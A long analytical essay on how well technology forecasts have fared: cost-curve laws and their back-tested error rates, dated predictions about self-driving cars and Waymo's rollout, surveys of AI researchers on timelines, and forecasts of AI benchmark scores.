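### How well the laws predicted costs

Nagy and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For a series of past dates, they fitted each formula to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. This is an out-of-sample test, which checks a fitted trend against data not used to fit it.

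Of the formulas that Nagy and colleagues compared, Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind. For all of them, the square root of the error grew by about 0.025 for each year of lead time, where the error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. The paper's abstract describes this as "2.5% per year", which is easy to misread as a 2.5% error in the cost itself. The middle of the paper's estimates implies that a forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

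The errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas, so accuracy depends more on whether the product is easy to forecast, as beer is, than on which formula the forecaster picks. One formula, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent errors in out-of-sample tests, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later back-test, found that the two laws' errors usually go in the same direction and are similar in size, so checking one law against the other helps a forecaster little.

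Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large an error a forecaster should expect when using only Moore's law to predict technology costs. For each of 53 technologies, and for every year with enough earlier data, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous six years of data and projected it up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts in total.

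The trends sometimes changed, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although fewer technologies had enough data to test this.

Their choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. They began with 66 and removed 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in 1975 couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. The errors they found are therefore likely to be smaller than those to expect for a technology whose long-run improvement is still in doubt.

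### Deriving the size of the error

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, and n is a shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes a product 10% more expensive this year, the model's forecast for every later year is also 10% higher than it would have been. A trend line fitted in the usual way would instead predict that the cost returns to the line.

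After τ more years, the logarithm of cost will be

yₜ + μτ + (the sum of τ new shocks).

The forecaster doesn't know μ, so she uses its average over the last m yearly changes, μ̂, and predicts yₜ + μ̂τ. Subtracting her forecast from the outcome leaves the error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ new shocks).

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the new shocks contribute τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add:

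variance of the error = K² (τ + τ²/m).

She doesn't know K either, and has to estimate it from the same m changes. This makes large errors more likely relative to her estimate, and the expected squared error, measured in units of her estimated variance, becomes

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The formula works only if m is greater than 3. Because m counts yearly changes, six years of data give m = 5, which makes the factor in front 4/2 = 2.

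Suppose that a product's cost has halved every two years, that the forecaster has six years of data, and that she estimates K at 0.28. This is about the volatility that Farmer and Lafond found in technologies improving this fast. If the cost today is 100, she gets:

| Lead time τ (years) | From new shocks, τ | From the uncertain drift, τ²/5 | Sum × 2 | Square root | Forecast cost | Forecast plus or minus one typical error |
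|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.55 | 71 | 46 to 109 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 3.10 | 35 | 15 to 84 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 5.14 | 12.5 | 3 to 53 |

The last column shows the forecast multiplied and divided by e^(0.28 × the square root). At one year, nearly all the uncertainty comes from new shocks, but at six years, more than half comes from not knowing the drift. A typical six-year error is a factor of 4.2, or about two halvings, so the cost could easily be four years ahead of or behind the trend.

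Even these ranges are too narrow. In the back-test, the squared errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to the tendency for a year of unusually fast progress to be followed by another. When they allowed for this, the model matched the size of the errors as well.

They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Rapid improvement therefore doesn't make a trend safer to extrapolate, and a cost that falls by 2% a year may be easier to predict than one that halves every two years.

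### Experts compared with trends

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts and trends more fairly than Mullins's sample allowed. For six energy technologies, they checked experts' probabilistic cost forecasts against actual costs in 2019, and did the same for forecasts they produced from past data using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws.

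The trend models' ranges, which were meant to contain the actual cost 90% of the time, did so much more often than the experts' ranges. CMCC, a climate research institute that took part in the study, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' main fault was overconfidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same fault in earlier reviews, where actual values too often fell outside experts' ranges.

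However, both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because widespread policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Such errors can be large. For wind power, experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what experts had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* by Beiter, Wiser and colleagues.

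This is good evidence against trusting narrow ranges from experts, but only modest evidence that trend models are better in general. The forecasts looked no more than ten years ahead, and the same policies affected several of the six technologies, so the six results are not fully independent. The researchers advise against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

### Why the date of an application is harder to predict

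Even a forecaster who knows for certain that some measure of performance will double every two years can't predict when an application will become possible without knowing what level of performance it requires. If she knows only that it needs between 10 and 1,000 times today's level, the date is anywhere from 6.6 to 19.9 years away, a range of about 13 years.

Sometimes the required level is known. Farmer and Lafond imagine an energy technology that costs a third as much as solar panels did in 2013 and never gets cheaper. The price of solar panels was falling by about 10% a year, so they would catch up after

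ln 3 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 11 years,

or in about 2024. The forecaster can calculate this date because both technologies have a price in the same units. But it still isn't the date when solar electricity becomes cheaper than its rivals, because that also depends on installation, interest rates, sunshine and storage. Installation and other equipment had not been getting cheaper as fast as the panels themselves.

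*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthrough technologies. It suggests that tracking steady improvements in electronic components might produce better predictions. This could work for a product that becomes worth selling once its parts are cheap enough, but it helps much less when nobody knows what a technology still lacks.

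For decades, forecasters could predict fairly well how much cheaper computing would become, and Albright credited this trend for the success of the computing forecasts from 1967. But they couldn't use the trend to predict how much computing a machine would need to order a shop's stock for six months without a correction, or whether more computing would be enough. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has also been doubling at a measurable rate, but nobody knows which length corresponds to running a stockroom unaided.

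### When the back-tests apply to a new trend

**The measure has to stay the same.** A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same product in 2010 as in 1950, but televisions got better, so Farmer and Lafond's price data missed much of the progress in televisions. Farmer and Lafond expect that forecasts would have been more accurate if every technology had been measured in units that didn't change. Tests of AI often have a similar problem, since researchers replace old tests with harder ones and a score of 60% on one can't be compared with 60% on another.

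**The data have to cover enough time.** Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tested on a large share of their technologies. With 15 yearly changes instead of 5, the expected squared error at six years falls from 26.4 to 9.8. Measuring more often within the same period doesn't make the estimate of the drift more precise, because the average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. If the forecaster in the example had monthly data for the same period, she could estimate the size of the shocks much better, but the 7.2 that comes from the uncertain drift would remain. Even fifty AI models can therefore provide little information about the long-run rate if they were all released within two years.

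The choice of formula matters more for new technologies, which have the least data. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, shows that reasonable versions of Wright's law can give very different costs even when they assume the same learning rate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one remedy, in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each customer needs it adapted, instead of estimating its future cost. Researchers then apply the learning rates seen in similar technologies. In a check on solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

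**The process behind the trend has to continue.** The trend can still bend, because the back-test results include errors from technologies that changed course, but future changes shouldn't be larger or more frequent than those in the past. A long exponential trend is usually a series of S-shaped curves, as *The real cost of sequencing* explains, and it continues only while new techniques arrive to replace those reaching their limits.

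Progress can also speed up. The cost of reaching orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but *From Sputnik to Starship* finds signs that costs began to fall faster with experience around 2010, so a forecast made from earlier data would have been too pessimistic. Heat caused clock speeds to level off, and a forecaster who tracked only speed would have had little warning.

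## Self-driving cars

Cost trends can suggest when computing will be cheap, but not when a machine will be reliable enough to work unsupervised. Self-driving cars provide the best evidence on forecasts of reliability, because people have been making forecasts with specific dates for more than fifteen years, and paying passengers now travel in cars with nobody at the wheel. A taxi that drives well on 99 trips out of 100 still needs a driver, so a good demonstration showed little about whether a car could work unsupervised.

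### The forecasts and their outcomes

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. Most name a year before which something would not happen. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is his eighth annual update. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made about a dozen even-money bets in 2016 that self-driving ride-hailing would reach ten US cities by July 2023. In *Self-driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023), he explains why he lost them.

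Most of the outcomes depend on Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project. It had driverless taxis in 14 cities by 2 September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | By 2017 | About three years late |
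| Christiano | 2016 | Self-driving ride-hailing in ten US cities (60% likely) | By July 2023 | About three years late |
| Ford | 2016 | Cars without steering wheels carry passengers in a commercial service | By 2021 | Missed; Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | By the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis, also usable with drivers, "in 10 major US cities" | Not before 2025 | Correct; Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, without the dual use |
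| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis in one major city "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations" | Not before 2032 | Eight years too late, unless remote help disqualifies Waymo |
| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis "in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities" | Not before 2028 | Open |
| Brooks | 2018 | A major city reserves a large area for driverless cars | Between 2027 and 2031 | Open, but no city has announced plans |
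| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | By the end of 2020 | Missed; about 30 cars in 2025, with a safety monitor in each |

Brooks also keeps a chart of twenty forecasts by company executives, collected in 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by January 2026, and he judged that none had come true, even late. A few might count as late successes under a less strict definition of "driverless" than his, but none would have come true on time.

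Not everyone seems to have been this optimistic. Christiano recalls that almost everyone he asked in 2016 thought 50% was too high for his ten-city forecast, and that three people who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. This is one person's memory of conversations rather than a survey. But executives raising money had reasons to name early dates, and their promises got the headlines.

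Christiano's 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. If we treat July 2023 as his median date, the event came 2.5 to 3.2 years late on a lead time of just over seven years. That is an error of 34–44%, just outside the 30% window Mullins used for long-range forecasts. Christiano now thinks 30–40% would have been a sensible probability, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. In a comment under the post, he gave a new median of 2.5 years for driverless taxis in ten of the fifty largest US cities, which pointed to early 2026, and Waymo reached that mark within months of that date.

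### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well but were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. "Not before" forecasts make a good record easier to achieve, because they stay correct if the event never happens. For instance, he correctly predicted that no road would have a special lane for cars that communicate and drive close together before 2024. Nobody is planning one, so the forecast did little to help predict when such a lane would appear.

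Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, declared the fifty-city forecast correct about 18 months early. He expected Waymo to finish 2026 with ten cities and didn't think it could grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo had 14 cities by September, nine more than at the start of the year. It will have about 32 at the end of 2027 if it keeps adding nine every eight months, but more than fifty if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The forecast will probably prove correct, but Brooks should have waited for the deadline to judge it.

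Brooks is also inconsistent about what counts as driverless. For the fifty-city forecast, he agreed to include services in which remote staff help the cars, which makes the forecast easier to prove wrong. By the same rule, his forecast about passengers freely choosing pick-up and drop-off points failed in 2024, when Waymo's service in San Francisco already looked and felt like what he had described. That was eight years early for a forecast made fourteen years ahead. Brooks does have a fair objection on one point, since the cars still choose where to collect him and rarely stop right at his house.

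### The bet between Lee and Avent

In 2010 the journalist Timothy B. Lee bet his friend Ryan Avent $500 on whether, on the sixteenth birthday of Avent's daughter, a person without a driving licence could get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there (Lee, 2010, *A Bet*). The trip had to be legal and the car generally available to buy or hire, with nobody guiding it "either in the car or over the air".

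*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the bet came due in March 2026 and Lee won. The two friends didn't have to argue about remote help. At the end of 2025, Waymo served San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, and none of the five cities it had promised for 2026 was near the route.

Lee predicted the obstacles to self-driving cars better than their timing. He expected trouble from unusual road conditions, the long path from prototype to product, liability, and cautious regulators. But he doubted that consumers would have access to self-driving cars before the 2030s, and guessed that an authoritarian Asian country would deploy them first. Waymo was selling driverless rides near Phoenix by 2020. A sceptic was much safer betting against a 140-mile trip between two particular cities than betting that nobody would sell a driverless ride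 anywhere.

### From demonstration to service

Self-driving cars looked close in 2007, when cars with nobody inside drove around a mock town among other robots and human drivers. The contest was run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. By 2010, Lee thought that driving on typical roads in normal circumstances was practically solved, and that the hard part was everything that could go wrong.

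| Event | Date | Years since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars drive themselves through a mock town in traffic | 2007 | 0 |
| Google's self-driving project begins | 2009 | 2 |
| Waymo opens paid driverless rides to the public near Phoenix | October 2020 | 13 |
| Waymo serves more than ten cities | 2026 | 19 |

Paid service therefore began about 13 years after the demonstration, and large-scale service took roughly another six. Counting from the start of Google's project, which a Waymo presentation to the Maryland Department of Transportation (2025) dates to 2009, shortens the first wait to 11 years. In terms of the four milestones, the first wait runs from a test task to real work, and the second from real work to the beginnings of adoption.

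Driverless mileage has grown quickly since then. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 7.14 million at the end of October 2023. The total grew 38-fold in 32 months, doubling about every six months. In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles were providing more than 400,000 rides a week.

California's regulator publishes more detailed data, which Hubbard (2026) analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, its busiest month there and 50% more than in September 2025. Rides over the whole third quarter were 3% below the second, and Hubbard suggests this was partly because Waymo stopped using freeways from May until the end of July. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their third-quarter miles without a passenger.

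### Why it took so long

Brooks describes the kind of situation that keeps driverless cars from operating without human help. A delivery truck was parked on the steep hill outside his house, unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of it until it backed away, and it tried twice more before turning around. He thinks a remote worker probably told it where to go. A human driver would have understood that the truck wasn't about to move and found another way. Each situation like this is uncommon, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week meets many of them.

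Even a company with safe cars needs a long time to prove it. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars had the same rate, r, the probability of seeing no deaths in n miles would be

e^(−rn).

For a spotless record to be convincing at the usual 95% standard, this probability has to fall to 5%, which requires

n = ln 20 ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles.

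Any death during those miles would raise the number. In February 2023, Waymo announced its first million miles and counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police (Waymo (2023)). It passed 250 million miles only in 2026. Waymo also needed driverless miles to show that its cars were safe, but it couldn't responsibly drive those miles without some evidence of safety.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence on them arrived sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, found that Waymo's cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Over 7.14 million miles, that is about three crashes where human drivers would have had twenty. In a newer comparison, posted in September, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians and 86%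 fewer involving cyclists. The company has an interest in these comparisons, and they depend on matching its routes and conditions with those of human drivers. As late as January 2026, Zipper (2026) wrote in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know whether they are.

One serious crash could also end a business. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was ahead of Waymo in San Francisco until 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks says Cruise wasn't entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. Lee predicted in 2010 that carmakers would face larger lawsuits than human drivers do, and that regulators would fear being blamed for deaths they had permitted more than for deaths they had failed to prevent.

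Permits slowed even Waymo, the leader, which didn't get California's approval to expand into Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026. Lee also expected the political problems to follow the technical ones, because politicians wouldn't take up the question until prototypes had good safety records. That was only partly right, since Waymo was already carrying the public while the evidence on deaths was still years away.

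Robotaxis are also hard to run profitably. Brooks puts Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, or roughly $117,000 for each of its 3,000 vehicles. That has to cover the car and its sensors, charging, cleaning, insurance, remote staff and the miles driven without passengers. Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities, a sum few competitors could match.

### Who is driving a driverless car

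Kusano and colleagues define a rider-only trip as one without a human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Waymo's remote staff don't count as drivers because they only advise the car, for example by telling it which way to go round an obstacle, while the software does the driving. Waymo told Congress in a letter that it had never used remote driving on US roads (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). It said some staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

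Advice still counts as an intervention, though. Brooks wrote that interventions were believed to happen every few miles. They appear to be far less frequent in the California data, which show 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, and it means at least 96% of rides had no such stop.

The true number of requests for help may be higher. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time. If the California rate held for the whole fleet, four million miles a week would produce about 19,600 stops, or

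19,600 ÷ 168 hours ÷ 70 agents ≈ 1.7 per agent per hour.

That's a light workload, so either Waymo keeps a lot of spare staff for busy periods, or agents also answer requests that aren't included in the regulator's count of stops.

Seventy people can support 3,000 cars on an average day, but not when too many of the cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

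Other people do work that a taxi driver would have done. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close doors that passengers leave open, and it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. Rival companies rely on remote help as well. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven of them, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. It complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" and found large differences in their safety practices.

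Whether a forecast about self-driving cars counts as correct depends heavily on its wording. When Polymarket, a betting site, took bets on whether Tesla would launch a robotaxi service by the end of June 2025, its rules excluded programmes for employees or invited testers and cars that delivered themselves from the factory (Fortune, 2025). *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes a $10,000 bet between two programmers, Jeff Atwood and John Carmack, on whether cars that can drive themselves in all conditions will be commercially available in major cities by 2030. The bet specifies Level 5, the top of the industry's scale of automation. Waymo's current service wouldn't qualify, because it operates only in certain areas.

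### How far the comparison holds for software agents

Christiano warns against drawing broad conclusions from self-driving cars alone. Driving is unusual even among human jobs because most of it is easy, and the driver's main task is to avoid disaster in rare moments, with no chance to check the work. Software engineers can test their code before anyone relies on it, so he thinks there is little reason to expect unreliability to hold back AI software engineers as much.

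How reliable an agent must be depends heavily on the cost of its errors. Suppose an agent saves a shop manager $5 of time on each stock order, and a bad order costs $200. The agent is worth using if it gets fewer than one order in 40 wrong. Now suppose a robotaxi saves $1 a mile in driver's pay, and a death costs $10 million. Even counting only deaths, the robotaxi is worth using only if it causes fewer than one per ten million miles. The public expects better than that, because human drivers average about one death per 83 million miles. All these figures except the one for human drivers are invented, but no plausible choice would bring the two required error rates close together.

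A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a car's computer has to fit on board and use little power, which limits the size of the AI model it can run. An agent that orders stock can use a model in a data centre.

The comparison holds better for agents whose mistakes are hard to reverse, such as deleting a customer database, paying a fraudster or exposing people's personal data. People see a car crash immediately, but a small mistake such as a wrong price or a missed tax payment may go unnoticed for months and become expensive. Many businesses may also use the same model, so one unusual event could cause all their agents to fail or ask for help at the same time, as happened to Waymo's cars during the power cut.

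Christiano does accept one general lesson, that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than test results suggest. A commenter added that AI would probably spend a long time assisting people before it could replace them. For cars, assisting drivers and replacing them were largely separate stages, because a company couldn't sell driverless rides until it could trust the car with nobody at the wheel. A shop owner can give an agent real work much earlier, keep staff on hand to correct it, and accept occasional mistakes, such as eggs delivered to a kitchen without a stove.

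## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI

Forecasts about AI in general are better documented than forecasts about self-driving cars, many of which came from people who were selling the cars. Researchers have answered nearly the same questions in four surveys since 2016, and hundreds of forecasters have entered tournaments whose questions have since resolved. The surveys mostly concern events that haven't happened yet, so they are better evidence of how opinion changed than of who was right.

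### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

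*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, but the report appeared only in September 2026. The table's dates for this survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

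| Survey taken in | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

For six years, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019, put it at 2060. Respondents who had also taken part in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small enough that this could be chance. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier from one survey to the next. Most researchers seem to have changed their minds after seeing the products, which suggests that the surveys give poor early warning.

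Expert forecasts also changed much more for AI in general than for particular tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for AI in general moved 13 years earlier. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

The researchers' median date moved 19 years earlier, and the shift in opinion was larger than that, because a forecaster who learns nothing new should move her median date later as time passes. The invented forecaster's median date for a shop without stock corrections was the end of 2026. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2025, she can rule out dates that held 30% of her original probability. Half of the remaining 70% falls before about the end of September 2027, so her median moves nine months later although her view of the problem is the same.

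Metaculus users brought their forecasts forward even further. In 2020, they expected the first general AI system in roughly 50 years, but by early 2025 they expected it in about 2031, according to a review by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These dates aren't comparable with those from AI Impacts because the Metaculus question sets a lower bar. It requires one system that can pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions and solve programming problems.

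A forecaster who can predict that her date will soon move earlier should move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters came to see their old dates as too late, but it doesn't show that the new dates are right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes another wave of alarm in November 2026 among people who already expected advanced AI soon. The alarm followed a report by the research group METR, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check whether the alarm was justified.

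### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how likely each event was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. It asked the other half in which year the event's probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, respondents given fixed periods put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, and those given fixed probabilities, within 17. The question format changed the forecast nearly as much as all the AI progress between 2016 and 2024 did. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

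Forecasts were 69 years later when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. This gap is hard to defend, since an occupation seems to consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before answering about all occupations, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have imagined that automating an occupation meant employers actually adopting the machines, though they were told to ignore adoption. A survey about running a business would probably produce late dates too, since that sounds more like an occupation than a task.

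The way researchers combine survey answers also affects the headline date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each set of three, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Suppose half the respondents are sure that the event will happen in 2040 and the other half are sure that it will happen in 2100. The average then stays at 50% for sixty years, and one extra respondent on either side determines whether the headline date is 2040 or 2100.

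Organisers can also make mistakes when they report the results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a regular panel of AI experts and other forecasters. It asked them what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. The average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two measures differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow can still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

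The sample is another reason for caution. Only 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

### Early theorems and late laundry

Some of the surveys' forecasts for individual tasks can now be checked. In 2016, respondents expected 20 of 32 milestones within ten years. They gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots were doing that by about 2023. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still placed that in the future.

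The largest error so far is in mathematics. In 2023, researchers did not expect AI to be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals until 2045. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews computer-checked results from AI agents. If at least one of these results is good enough for a top journal, AI had reached this milestone by August 2026, about 19 years early.

Forecasts about AI research also seem to have been too late. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a large language model (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems, includes fine-tuning GPT-2, an older language model. At the end of 2025, the best AI's average score across five of the problems was above the human expert baseline. This suggests that the milestone came two or three years early, although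 RE-Bench doesn't test exactly the same task.

It is difficult to prove that any of these forecasts was too early, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chooses to. Laundry-folding might have met that definition for years without anyone outside the laboratories knowing.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

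Forecasts of test scores avoid this problem because anyone can look up the score. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to forecast AI test results. The tests included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
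|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters had expected the best MATH score to reach 52% only in 2025, so four years of predicted progress took about one year. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. However, image classifiers improved less than forecast at resisting deliberately altered pictures.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, mainly about threats to humanity. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. In 2025, the institute scored the questions whose answers were known by then. Four of them concerned AI tests, including QuALITY, which measures how well a model understands long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

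| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score as high as it was | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score as high as it was | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best QuALITY score as high as it was | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster whose distributions are right will, on average, give a 50% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one. A low number in any one of the first three rows could be bad luck, but the superforecasters averaged 12% across those three tests and the experts 30%. Both groups' forecasts were much too low, though the same advances in AI affected all three tests, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

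The olympiad forecasts were further off. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected it to take 13 years and were ten years too late, while the experts had expected eight years and were five years too late. No system solved the hardest problem in 2025, but several had perfect scores a year later.

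The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions that had resolved, including those on climate and disease, so superforecasters hadn't lost their general skill. They seem to have relied too heavily on the assumption that dramatic change is unlikely, which works well for most subjects but worked badly for AI.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen AI progress exceed expectations several times. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that most respondents had some experience with AI, but usually no more than five years. They were not a cross-section of experts. Half expected machines that can do every task by 2030, 12 years earlier than the date from AI Impacts'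 2024 survey.

The last column below divides the median forecaster's predicted improvement by the actual improvement, so 1 is a perfect forecast and a lower number means progress was faster than expected.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Predicted ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
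| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

These forecasts were good for a year in which some scores more than doubled, and far better than those of 2021 and 2022. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a score of 66.3%, but that score was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the error to about 13 percentage points. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, which makes its scores harder to compare over time.

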